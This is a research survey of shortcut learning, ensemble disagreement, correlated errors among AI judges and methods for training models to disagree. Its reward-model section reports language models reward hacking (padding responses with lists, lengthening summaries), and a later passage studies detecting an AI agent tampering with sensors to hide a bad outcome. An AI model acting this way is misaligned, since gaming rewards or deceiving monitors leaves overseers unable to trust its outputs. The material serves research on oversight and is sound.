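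Their main dataset has one linear cue and 49 five-slab cues, each of which predicts the label perfectly. They trained three kinds of network, then shuffled the values of some cues across the examples to break their link to the label, and measured how well the networks still separated the classes. Shuffling the linear cue cut the score from 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance, while shuffling the other 49 together left it at 1.0. A wide network trained with 249 complex cues and one simple cue gave the same result. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear cue reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the complex cues were learnable.

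Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that place a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class always shows a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs had no effect on their answers, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent. Ensembles of separately trained networks also relied only on the simplest cue. A rule that defers only when the networks disagree would therefore put every picture of a 1 above a car in the truck class, without deferring.

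They also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The data have a linear cue with the values −1 and 1, a three-slab cue in which one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or 1, and many columns of noise. After training, the weights on the linear cue are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab cue, where d is the number of inputs. The slab weights hardly change because the gradients from examples at −1 and 1 nearly cancel, while the gradients for the linear weights point in the same direction on every batch. Once the network has used the linear cue to reduce its error, little error remains to drive further learning.

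In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear cue so that it could predict at most 95 per cent of labels, while each slab cue still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the linear cue, which was simpler, and scored about 95 per cent on test data. They fitted 98 to 100 per cent of the training examples, so a tolerance of two points on training error would include them in the Rashomon set, even though a rule using a slab cue would score about five points higher on test data.

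Similar behaviour occurs outside such artificial data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image networks often learned from a few coarse cues, even though the many fine-grained cues predicted better.

### Which cue do networks use when all are equally good?

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used images of simple objects that vary in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In training, the four cues always changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the three classes. The test images mixed the cues freely. A network that follows colour alone scores 100 per cent on these images if they are labelled by colour, and 33.3 per cent if they are labelled by any other cue.

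Three types of network, each trained from ten random initialisations, all scored close to 100 per cent for colour. Two of them were at chance for everything else, and the third picked up a little scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order was the same for every type. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so they had probably also used an unlabelled cue.

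To estimate the complexity of each cue, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn to label the images by that cue with less than 1 per cent training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. The order of these sizes matches the order in which the third network used the cues.

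Rules based on shape, scale or orientation were still in the Rashomon set. The researchers trained networks on images that mixed the cues freely and were labelled by one of these three. The networks learned to use those cues, and they also fit the ambiguous training images, where all the cues agree. The researchers then moved each network's weights a random distance and retrained it on the ambiguous images. The farther they moved the weights, the more often networks that had used shape, scale or orientation switched to colour, while the colour networks kept using colour. Almost every network along a path of near-zero training error from a colour network to an orientation network used colour.

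This is further evidence for the volume hypothesis, since the colour networks seem to fill the most weight space. Scimeca and colleagues explain the pattern with an earlier result that the probability that a random network computes a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Each extra bit in that description lowers this upper limit by a constant factor.

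### When the simplest cue does not win

More data sometimes moves a network off a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule p with the lowest total description cost:

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A complex but more accurate rule beats a shortcut when

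N > (L_complex − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_complex)

If the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits, and the cues their networks used changed with the amount of data as predicted. But when the shortcut matches every training label, the complex rule saves nothing per label, so no amount of data causes a switch. In this theory, very large datasets carry a different risk, because the learner can eventually adopt a complicated cue that is specific to the sources of its training data and may fail elsewhere.

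Simplicity may not be the property that matters. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) attributes early reliance on shortcuts to variance, since colour accounts for most of the variation between coloured digits. Both explanations predict that networks will use colour to classify those digits. Simplicity bias can also be useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites work in which a stronger bias improved performance on image tasks, and argues that the bias's role depends on the kind of task.

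The bias also depends on the training procedure. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a new method that got networks to use the photograph in Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph images.

Separate runs vary more when many shortcuts are about equally easy to learn. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made a set of digit images with many colour shortcuts and found that separately trained models used different ones. They illustrate the benefit of averaging such models with a brown dog on grass. One model has learned that cows stand on grass, and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another has learned that camels are brown, and gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 correctly favour dog. A consensus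 rule would defer on this image because the two models disagree.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note in *Predicting is not Understanding* that different initialisations do not always produce significantly different models. Their method found predictive features that ordinary training had missed.

### How many runs does it take to find a dissenter?

Suppose each training run independently returns the colour rule with probability p and the shape rule otherwise. The chance that n runs all return the colour rule is pⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one shape rule, the engineer needs

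n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

If p is close to 1, this is roughly 3 / (1 − p).

| Chance that a run returns the colour rule | Five runs all do | Ten runs all do | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 2,995 |

If each training run has probability p = 0.95 of learning the colour rule, an engineer who trains five models will probably find that all five learned it, and even ten models will all learn it more often than not. With p = 0.999, the engineer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding a model that learned a different rule, which isn't feasible for any large model.

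These figures are optimistic when the runs share a starting point. Suppose an engineer pretrains five networks, fine-tunes each one five times, and the pretraining seed alone determines which cue a network uses. If all 25 runs were independent, the chance that they all use colour would be 28 per cent at p = 0.95. But only the five pretraining runs are independent, so the chance is 77 per cent.

### Reward models that share a weakness

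In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models in this five-by-five pattern. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use these scores to select or train for better responses. A language model can then earn high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking.

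A reward model r learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses to a prompt x. It estimates the probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ as σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This estimate depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero, because otherwise a median or minimum across models would not be meaningful.

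Researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy with five seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with the source. On held-out data, the standard deviation of accuracy across each set of 25 models was only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

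The reward models disagreed when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose responses. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the chosen responses much lower than the model that had picked them. Models that differed from it only in the fine-tuning seed gave scores closer to that model's. The gap persisted in larger models. On the Reddit and conversation tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to earn a high reward, made the reward models disagree even more.

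Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an ensemble, for instance by averaging their scores. To judge the results, they used a larger reward model and counted how often it preferred the selected response to an ordinary one. For the largest models on the Reddit task, the win rates were:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
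| Ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble of five pretraining seeds | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models, so it might share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the comparisons, as a judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model, which had underestimated it.

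The ensembles did not end the reward hacking. The trained language models drifted far from the human comparison data in five ways, and every member of the ensemble rewarded the drift. In the conversation task, about 8 per cent of responses in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning, this rose to roughly 50 per cent for three of the five members and for the ensemble as a whole. In the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest stretch they shared with the original post. When training rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles helped least on this task, probably because every model had learned the same easy strategy.

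Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push responses that far from the data. It also searches for high scores, so it tends to find the errors that all the members share, which makes it a harsher test than an ordinary distribution shift. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models together gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but prolonged training still raised the reward while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

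### Models from different developers

Language models from different companies often make similar errors, even though they differ in training data and design and not only in seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

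Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ between n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

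n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, the result is 1.41. Frontier models from different companies shared about as much error as three Gemini models did. The errors of frontier models were much less correlated with those of weaker open models, at 0.07, but adding the weaker models to a panel did not improve its majority vote over that of the three frontier judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Together the models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, though not always with the same label. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, compared with the 0.01 per cent expected from independent models of this accuracy. Accepting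 only unanimous answers would still give a much lower error rate than using the best single model, which was wrong on 28 per cent of all items, but it would leave about 68 per cent of items unanswered. Some of these errors are debatable, since the right answer was whichever label most people had chosen and people often disagreed.

Shared errors also occur in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

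Some of this overlap could come from hard questions, or from mistakes in the answer key that make good models look wrong together. Difficulty explains little of it in the two studies of judges. Kohli attributes about 7 per cent of the shortfall from independent voting to difficulty, and Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for it hardly changed the correlations among frontier models on their main dataset. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science questions on which four models had agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two were not genuine shared errors. In one of the other four, all the models made the same unit error, giving an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram, so asking all four was no safer than asking one.

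### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

As with the seed experiments, a single disagreement between near-optimal models proves that several explanations fit the data, but agreement may mean only that training rarely or never produces a model that disagrees.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a related limit for models that give scores. Suppose five judges each give a response 8 out of 10. The response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and have been overrated by five points by every judge. The scores are the same in both cases, so detecting the shared error requires information beyond the scores, such as a trusted label.

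Afrin and Shihab also show that disagreement can be a misleading measure of error. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part with variance C plus an individual part with variance U. The average of J judges then has an error variance of C + U/J, and their expected disagreement is U(J − 1)/J. For five judges with C = 1 and U = 0.1, the error variance is 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. If C = 0 and U = 1, the disagreement is ten times as large, at 0.8, but the error variance is only 0.2.

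A few agreeing runs are only weak evidence that training always returns the same rule. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that training always returns the colour rule and a 50 per cent chance that it returns the shape rule one time in 20. Five runs that all return the colour rule raise the first probability only to 56 per cent, and ten raise it to 63 per cent. A single run that returns the shape rule reduces it to zero.

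Even if training always returned the colour rule, other rules could still fit the data. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, rules based on the complex cues fitted the data perfectly, but standard training did not return them. Agreement is more informative when an engineer can list the whole Rashomon set, as with small decision trees, because it then shows that no near-optimal model in that class disagrees. The trees can still all be wrong if the class or the training data exclude the right rule.

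## Can models be trained to disagree on purpose?

If only one training run in 1,000 produces a model that uses the shape rule, waiting for one is impractical. An engineer can instead train one model in the usual way, then train another to fit the same labels while contradicting the first. Researchers call this diversification. Both models must label the training objects correctly, so they have to disagree on other inputs, which need no labels.

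In the two-cue example, suppose the engineer collects some round objects that are not red and some red objects that are not round. If the first model has learned the colour rule, only the shape rule fits the training labels and contradicts the first model on all the new objects. If the first model has learned the "both" rule, the same procedure returns the "either" rule. Neither of these rules is correct, but a consensus rule over the pair would still defer on every mismatched object.

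### Contradicting the first model

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, turn this idea into a training method called D-BAT. They train a first model h₁ on the labelled data, then choose a second model h₂ to minimise

(loss of h₂ on the labelled data) + α × (average of A(x) over the unlabelled inputs)

A(x) = −log[ p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0) ]

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0 for the input x, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The bracket is the chance that the two models give different labels if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities. If both models give label 1 a probability of 90 per cent, the bracket is 0.18 and A is 1.71. If h₂ lowers its probability to 10 per cent, the bracket is 0.82 and A is 0.20. The weight α sets how strongly h₂ must disagree. With more than two classes, the method takes the class that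 one of the models predicts and treats it as "yes" and all the others as "no".

Pagliardini and colleagues justify the method by assuming that some rule is optimal on both the training distribution and the new one. The first model's error on the new distribution then cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits the training data, so finding the rule that disagrees most gives an upper bound on that error. They also prove that, in a setting almost identical to the two-cue example, D-BAT's second model learns shape if the first has learned colour and the unlabelled objects cover the combinations missing from training.

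"Agree to Disagree" tested D-BAT on three image datasets with a complete spurious correlation. In one, each handwritten digit always has its own colour. In the other two, a digit appears beside an item of clothing or a vehicle, and both halves of the image predict the label. The test images removed the correlation, so that only the digit's shape, the clothing or the vehicle, respectively, predicted the label. The table shows the accuracy of the better of D-BAT's two models.

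| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

Ordinary training did little better than chance, which is 10 per cent for the digits and 50 per cent for the others. For the last column, the unlabelled images showed different things, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. The second model still improved, but by much less on the vehicles. The coloured-digit figure in that column comes from an easier version with five digits, where ordinary training reached 27.1 per cent.

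The gains on real data were uneven. In detecting cancer in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent when the unlabelled images came from that same hospital, and to 88.8 per cent when they came from a different one. In recognising everyday objects in a new style of picture, accuracy rose only from 50.4 to 51.1 per cent, which is within the noise.

Disagreement learned on one set of unfamiliar inputs can carry over to others. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of small photographs, used five other classes as the unlabelled data, and then tested the ensembles on images from a separate collection. Ordinary ensembles often gave a class more than 90 per cent probability on these images, while the D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70 per cent. On familiar images, the D-BAT ensembles were nearly as accurate as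 the ordinary ones, at 91.2 per cent against 92.

D-BAT can also introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled photographs all come from another camera, the second model can follow the colour rule on the old camera's images and reverse it on the new camera's. It then fits the labels and disagrees with the first model on the unlabelled photographs without learning anything about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two sources apart is easier than learning a different cue.

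### Making two heads independent

DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains models to make statistically independent predictions, so that one model's answer gives no information about another's. It does not maximize disagreement, because a model that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same cue. The models are "heads", separate output layers on one shared network, and DivDis trains them all at once.

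The measure of dependence is the mutual information between two heads' predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ on the unlabelled inputs:

I(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁)p(ŷ₂) )

This compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. Suppose each head answers 1 on half of the inputs. If they always agree, the mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if they always contradict each other, and it is zero if they agree on half the inputs with each answer equally common among those. The full objective is

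Σ (training loss of each head) + λ₁ Σ I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

The middle sum runs over pairs of heads. The last term penalises heads whose mix of predicted labels differs from an expected mix p(y), usually the mix in the training labels. This term is necessary because a head that gives every unlabelled input the same label is independent of any other head.

In the two-cue example, suppose the unlabelled data contain all four kinds of object in equal numbers. The mutual information between the colour and shape rules is then zero. For every other pair of the four rules that fit the training data, it is either 0.12 or 0.31 bits, so the loss favours the two rules that each use a single cue.

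Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the bird photographs after removing every mismatched pair of bird and background. The unlabelled images came from the original validation set, which still included mismatched pairs. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 7.0 per cent because the network mostly followed the background. A standard ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 per cent, below the 50 per cent of random guessing, and DivDis scored 82.4 per cent.

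The results were similar on a text task in which the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Every contradiction in the training data contained a negation word. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.8 per cent with ordinary training to 71.5 per cent with DivDis. On photographs of faces, DivDis did better than ordinary training on three of four tasks. On the fourth, which linked wavy hair with high cheekbones, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for ordinary training.

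DivDis gave a small improvement on a shortcut that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors inserted to treat it, and a network can learn to rely on the drain. DivDis raised the score for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

Every head fits the training labels, so those labels cannot be used to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues sort the unlabelled inputs by how far the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the few with the largest differences, and keep the head that gets the most of these right. With two heads and a yes/no question, exactly one head is right on each input where they disagree, so every label on such an input helps to choose between them.

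DivDis used 16 labels by default to choose between heads. On the digit-and-vehicle images, one label was enough to find the better head, compared with about 32 when the images to label were chosen at random. On the bird images, DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels.

The labels helped only because the heads had learned different cues. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to a standard ensemble of two networks, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 36.0 per cent, only slightly above the 34.8 per cent without it.

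A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions each head relied on, which showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. One training image was enough to tell the heads apart, but the person had to already know that the vehicle was the intended cue.

A consensus rule would defer on the same inputs that Lee and colleagues send for labelling. A human's first few answers to deferred cases could therefore also show which head to keep, provided one of the heads has learned the right rule.

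### The unlabelled data have to suit the method

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that both methods depend heavily on the mix of unlabelled inputs. They describe this mix by its spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct answer.

Their main example uses points in a square, with a horizontal coordinate x₁ and a vertical coordinate x₂, each between −1 and 1. The correct label is 1 when x₁ is positive, and the shortcut predicts 1 when x₂ is negative. The training points come only from the top-left and bottom-right quadrants, where the correct rule and the shortcut agree. The models are straight lines through the centre, and the first model learns the shortcut. To compare the losses fairly, Benoit and colleagues also train DivDis one model at a time. The second model then depends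 on the unlabelled points:

| Unlabelled points | Second model with D-BAT | Second model with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two missing quadrants (ratio 0) | Correct rule | Diagonal line between the shortcut and the correct rule |
| An even mix (ratio 0.5) | Reverse of the shortcut | Correct rule |

D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled point, which works when the shortcut is wrong on all of them. When the unlabelled points are split evenly between the training quadrants and the missing ones, the models should agree on the half in the training quadrants. Rewarding disagreement there produces a rule that gets every training label wrong. DivDis rewards disagreement on half the points, so it works with the even split. When all the unlabelled points lie in the missing quadrants, it learns a line that splits those quadrants in two.

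Image networks followed the same pattern. On the digit-and-vehicle images, D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other ratios, their accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and changing the weight α or the number of models did not make up for the loss.

As the ratio approaches 1, both methods fall to chance. If the shortcut matches the correct label on every unlabelled input, the data can't be used to tell the two rules apart, so no method of rewarding disagreement can help.

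The choice of network matters too. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and pretraining methods on the birds and on pictures of everyday objects. The second-best choice performed up to 20 points worse than the best, and no choice was best on both datasets. Accuracy on a standard image benchmark did not predict which network would do well.

Training more models did not close this gap. With the second-best network on the birds, D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 per cent with two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed between 48 and 52 per cent, and its performance dropped when the researchers used as many as 64 heads.

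Benoit and colleagues explain why disagreement alone cannot be enough. A flexible network can give the unlabelled inputs any labels while still fitting the training data, so 100 yes/no inputs allow 2^100 labellings. They prove that for 100 such inputs there are 199 rules, no two of which agree on more than half of the inputs, and none of which is right on more than half, so a diverse set can be useless. Diversification succeeds in practice only because networks learn some rules more readily than others, and a network prevented from using the cue it learns most easily tends to learn the next easiest. The simplicity bias that keeps ordinary training from finding the shape rule thus also helps a diversified model find it, as long as shape is the next easiest cue.

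The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task in which a simple fully connected network and a ResNet-18 tended to learn different shortcuts. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2 per cent accuracy with the simple network and 56.7 per cent with the ResNet. With another set and the same training data, the figures were 55.4 and 77.0 per cent.

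### Disagreeing on only some inputs

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to remove the dependence on one particular mix of unlabelled inputs. Their method, ACE, requires only a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the possible rules conflict. For two rules, the mix rate is 1 minus the spurious ratio.

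ACE trains two heads on the labelled data. For each unlabelled input, it calculates p₁(0)p₂(1), the chance that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, and p₁(1)p₂(0), the chance of the reverse. It takes the k inputs with the highest value of the first product and trains head 1 to answer 0 and head 2 to answer 1 more confidently on them. It does the same for the second product, with the answers reversed, and ignores the other inputs. With a batch of 64 unlabelled inputs and a lower bound of 0.5, k is 16 in each direction. The heads begin with small accidental differences, and training increases them where they are largest.

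Daniels and colleagues prove the conditions under which the correct pair of rules minimises each loss. For ACE, it does so whenever the assumed lower bound on the mix rate does not exceed the true rate. D-BAT needs a mix rate of exactly 1. DivDis needs the two rules to be independent on the unlabelled data, which means a mix rate of 0.5 when both answers are equally common. These conditions match what Benoit and colleagues found. Meeting them does not guarantee success, because other pairs of rules may also minimise the loss.

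They compared the methods on six datasets with complete spurious correlations at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was best at a mix rate of 0.1 and lost accuracy as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 was best at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates, where its assumption was false. An engineer therefore still needs a rough idea of how common the conflicts are.

Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the true rate from the loss on unlabelled validation data, which should rise once the bound exceeds that rate. The signal was very strong on the artificial datasets and moderate on the realistic ones. They chose the cut-off for a "substantial" rise by looking at the true rates and test results, so it may not work as well on new problems.

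ACE also works when the correlation is incomplete. In the original bird photographs, about 5 per cent of the training images break the link between bird and background. Worst-group accuracy was 51.1 per cent with ordinary training, 67.7 with DivDis and 70.9 with ACE at a bound of 0.5. The difference between DivDis and ACE is within the variation between runs. However, ACE's other head identified the background with 90.7 per cent accuracy, against 72.9 for DivDis, so ACE's two heads separated the cues more cleanly.

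Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to detecting tampered measurements. A monitoring model is trained on cases with reliable sensors, so "the diamond is in the vault" and "the sensors show a diamond" are always both true or both false. In later cases, an AI agent may have interfered with the sensors to hide a bad outcome. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing detector. On the other, it beat the simple baselines but not that detector. Unlike ACE, the best detector trains on cases in which the sensors contradict one another, so it depends on some tampering attempts being incomplete.

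Like D-BAT's second model, ACE's heads may still disagree over an irrelevant feature of the new inputs while fitting the training labels. Daniels and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation.

### Training a rival to bound the error

A rival model can also help to estimate how badly an existing model will do on a new source. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from a simple identity. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two models as the share of new inputs on which they disagree minus the share of training-like inputs on which they disagree. If the "rival" is the true labelling, disagreement with it is the same thing as error, so

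error on new source = error on training source + discrepancy with the true labelling

Nobody knows the true labelling of the new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a model that agrees with the existing model on the training source and disagrees with it on the new one as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

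error on new source ≤ measured error on training source + measured discrepancy with the critic + √[ (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm) ]

Here n is the number of labelled inputs from the training source and m the number of unlabelled inputs from the new one. Suppose a model errs on 5 per cent of inputs from the training source, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 per cent of inputs from that source and 32 per cent from the new one. With 10,000 inputs from each source and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.7 points, so the model's error rate on the new source is at most about 38 per cent.

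If a model in the two-cue example has learned the colour rule and half the objects in a new source are mismatched, a critic that uses shape will agree with the model on all the training data and disagree on half the new objects. The bound on the model's error is then 50 per cent plus a small sampling term, and the true error is 50 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption about the critic, though Rosenfeld and Garg stress that no method can bound error under shift without some assumption. Their critics are linear rules applied to the trained network's features. If the network has discarded shape, no such critic can find the shape rule, and the bound may be near zero while the error is 50 per cent. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that trained networks usually keep enough information for a simple rule to do well under shift. Pagliardini and colleagues are more doubtful about feature extractors,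 because simplicity bias may already have removed the complex cue.

Rosenfeld and Garg's bound held in almost every test across many image datasets and training methods. The few failures all involved one type of learned representation. Earlier methods estimated accuracy well on average but tended to overestimate it, especially when the shift was severe. The bound remained informative even when accuracy had dropped by 70 points.

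The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained. The share of disagreements changes in jumps, so training needs a smooth loss instead, and the critic that minimises this loss may not be the one that disagrees most. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this happens with earlier losses, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any rule.

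Where the training source and the new source overlap, an ideal critic disagrees on every input that is more common in the new source. With ten classes, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees only once an input is 1.8 times as common in the new source as in the training source. It therefore misses some of the possible disagreement, and the resulting bound on the error can be too low.

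Marchant and colleagues designed a loss without this flaw. It produced a larger discrepancy than the existing losses in almost 80 per cent of the scenarios they tested, and performed much better on new, adversarially chosen inputs. They also show that D-BAT's objective is a version of the same quantity, in which the second model must match the true training labels instead of the first model's predictions.

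The bound gives an average for a whole source of inputs, so it can help an engineer decide whether to use a model on that source. It does not show which individual cases the model gets wrong.

### Methods that use only the training data

D-BAT, DivDis, ACE and the error bounds need unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. Two other methods make models differ with only the training data.

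Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients, which show how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. During training, they add a penalty for each pair of models g₁ and g₂ at every training point h:

penalty = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

The dot product is large when the two models are sensitive to the same features in the same way, and zero when they are sensitive to unrelated ones. In a linear version of the two-cue example, the colour rule's gradient points along the colour cue and the shape rule's along the shape cue, so their penalty is zero, while two models that both use colour have a positive penalty. If two models give the same answer at a training point but have different gradients there, their predictions diverge as the input moves away from that point, so the method can produce disagreement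 on new inputs without using such inputs in training.

Their test images had four blocks, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each block was enough to predict the label. When they trained 32 networks with different seeds, all of them relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance when only another block was informative. They then trained 96 networks with the penalty. The best network for each block scored 95.8 per cent on the digit, 84.7 on the house number, 71.7 on the clothing and 61.7 on the photograph. Networks trained with only one informative block scored 99.7, 89.7, 77.4 and 68.7 per cent respectively.

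These figures are for the best model on each test, which the researchers identified using test labels. Teney and colleagues say that doing well under shift requires information beyond ordinary training examples. Their method only postpones the need for that information until someone has to choose a model. A system that defers whenever the models disagree would not have to choose, but 96 models that rely on so many different cues could disagree very often.

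The method also seems fragile. When Lee and colleagues tried it on the altered bird photographs with two models, its worst-group accuracy was 33.4 per cent, no better than a standard ensemble's. When they doubled the width and height of the four-block images, it found only the digit. DivDis still found some of the other cues, though it had the advantage of unlabelled images in which the four blocks varied independently.

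Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use hard training examples in place of unlabelled data. They apply D-BAT's loss to the labelled images and give each image the weight

weight = (ensemble's loss on the image) / (average loss in the batch)²

The method gives the most weight to images that the ensemble gets wrong, but keeps all the weights low early in training, when the average loss is high and the ensemble's mistakes are a poor guide to which images are hard. To save computation, it compares one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. This made it practical on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images.

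Averaging the predictions of five such models gave 43.0 per cent accuracy on a set of especially difficult photographs, compared with 37.9 per cent for a single model. Averaging fifty gave 50.6 per cent.

This method is unlikely to work when a spurious correlation is complete, because pushing two models to disagree on a training example can only push one of them towards a wrong label.

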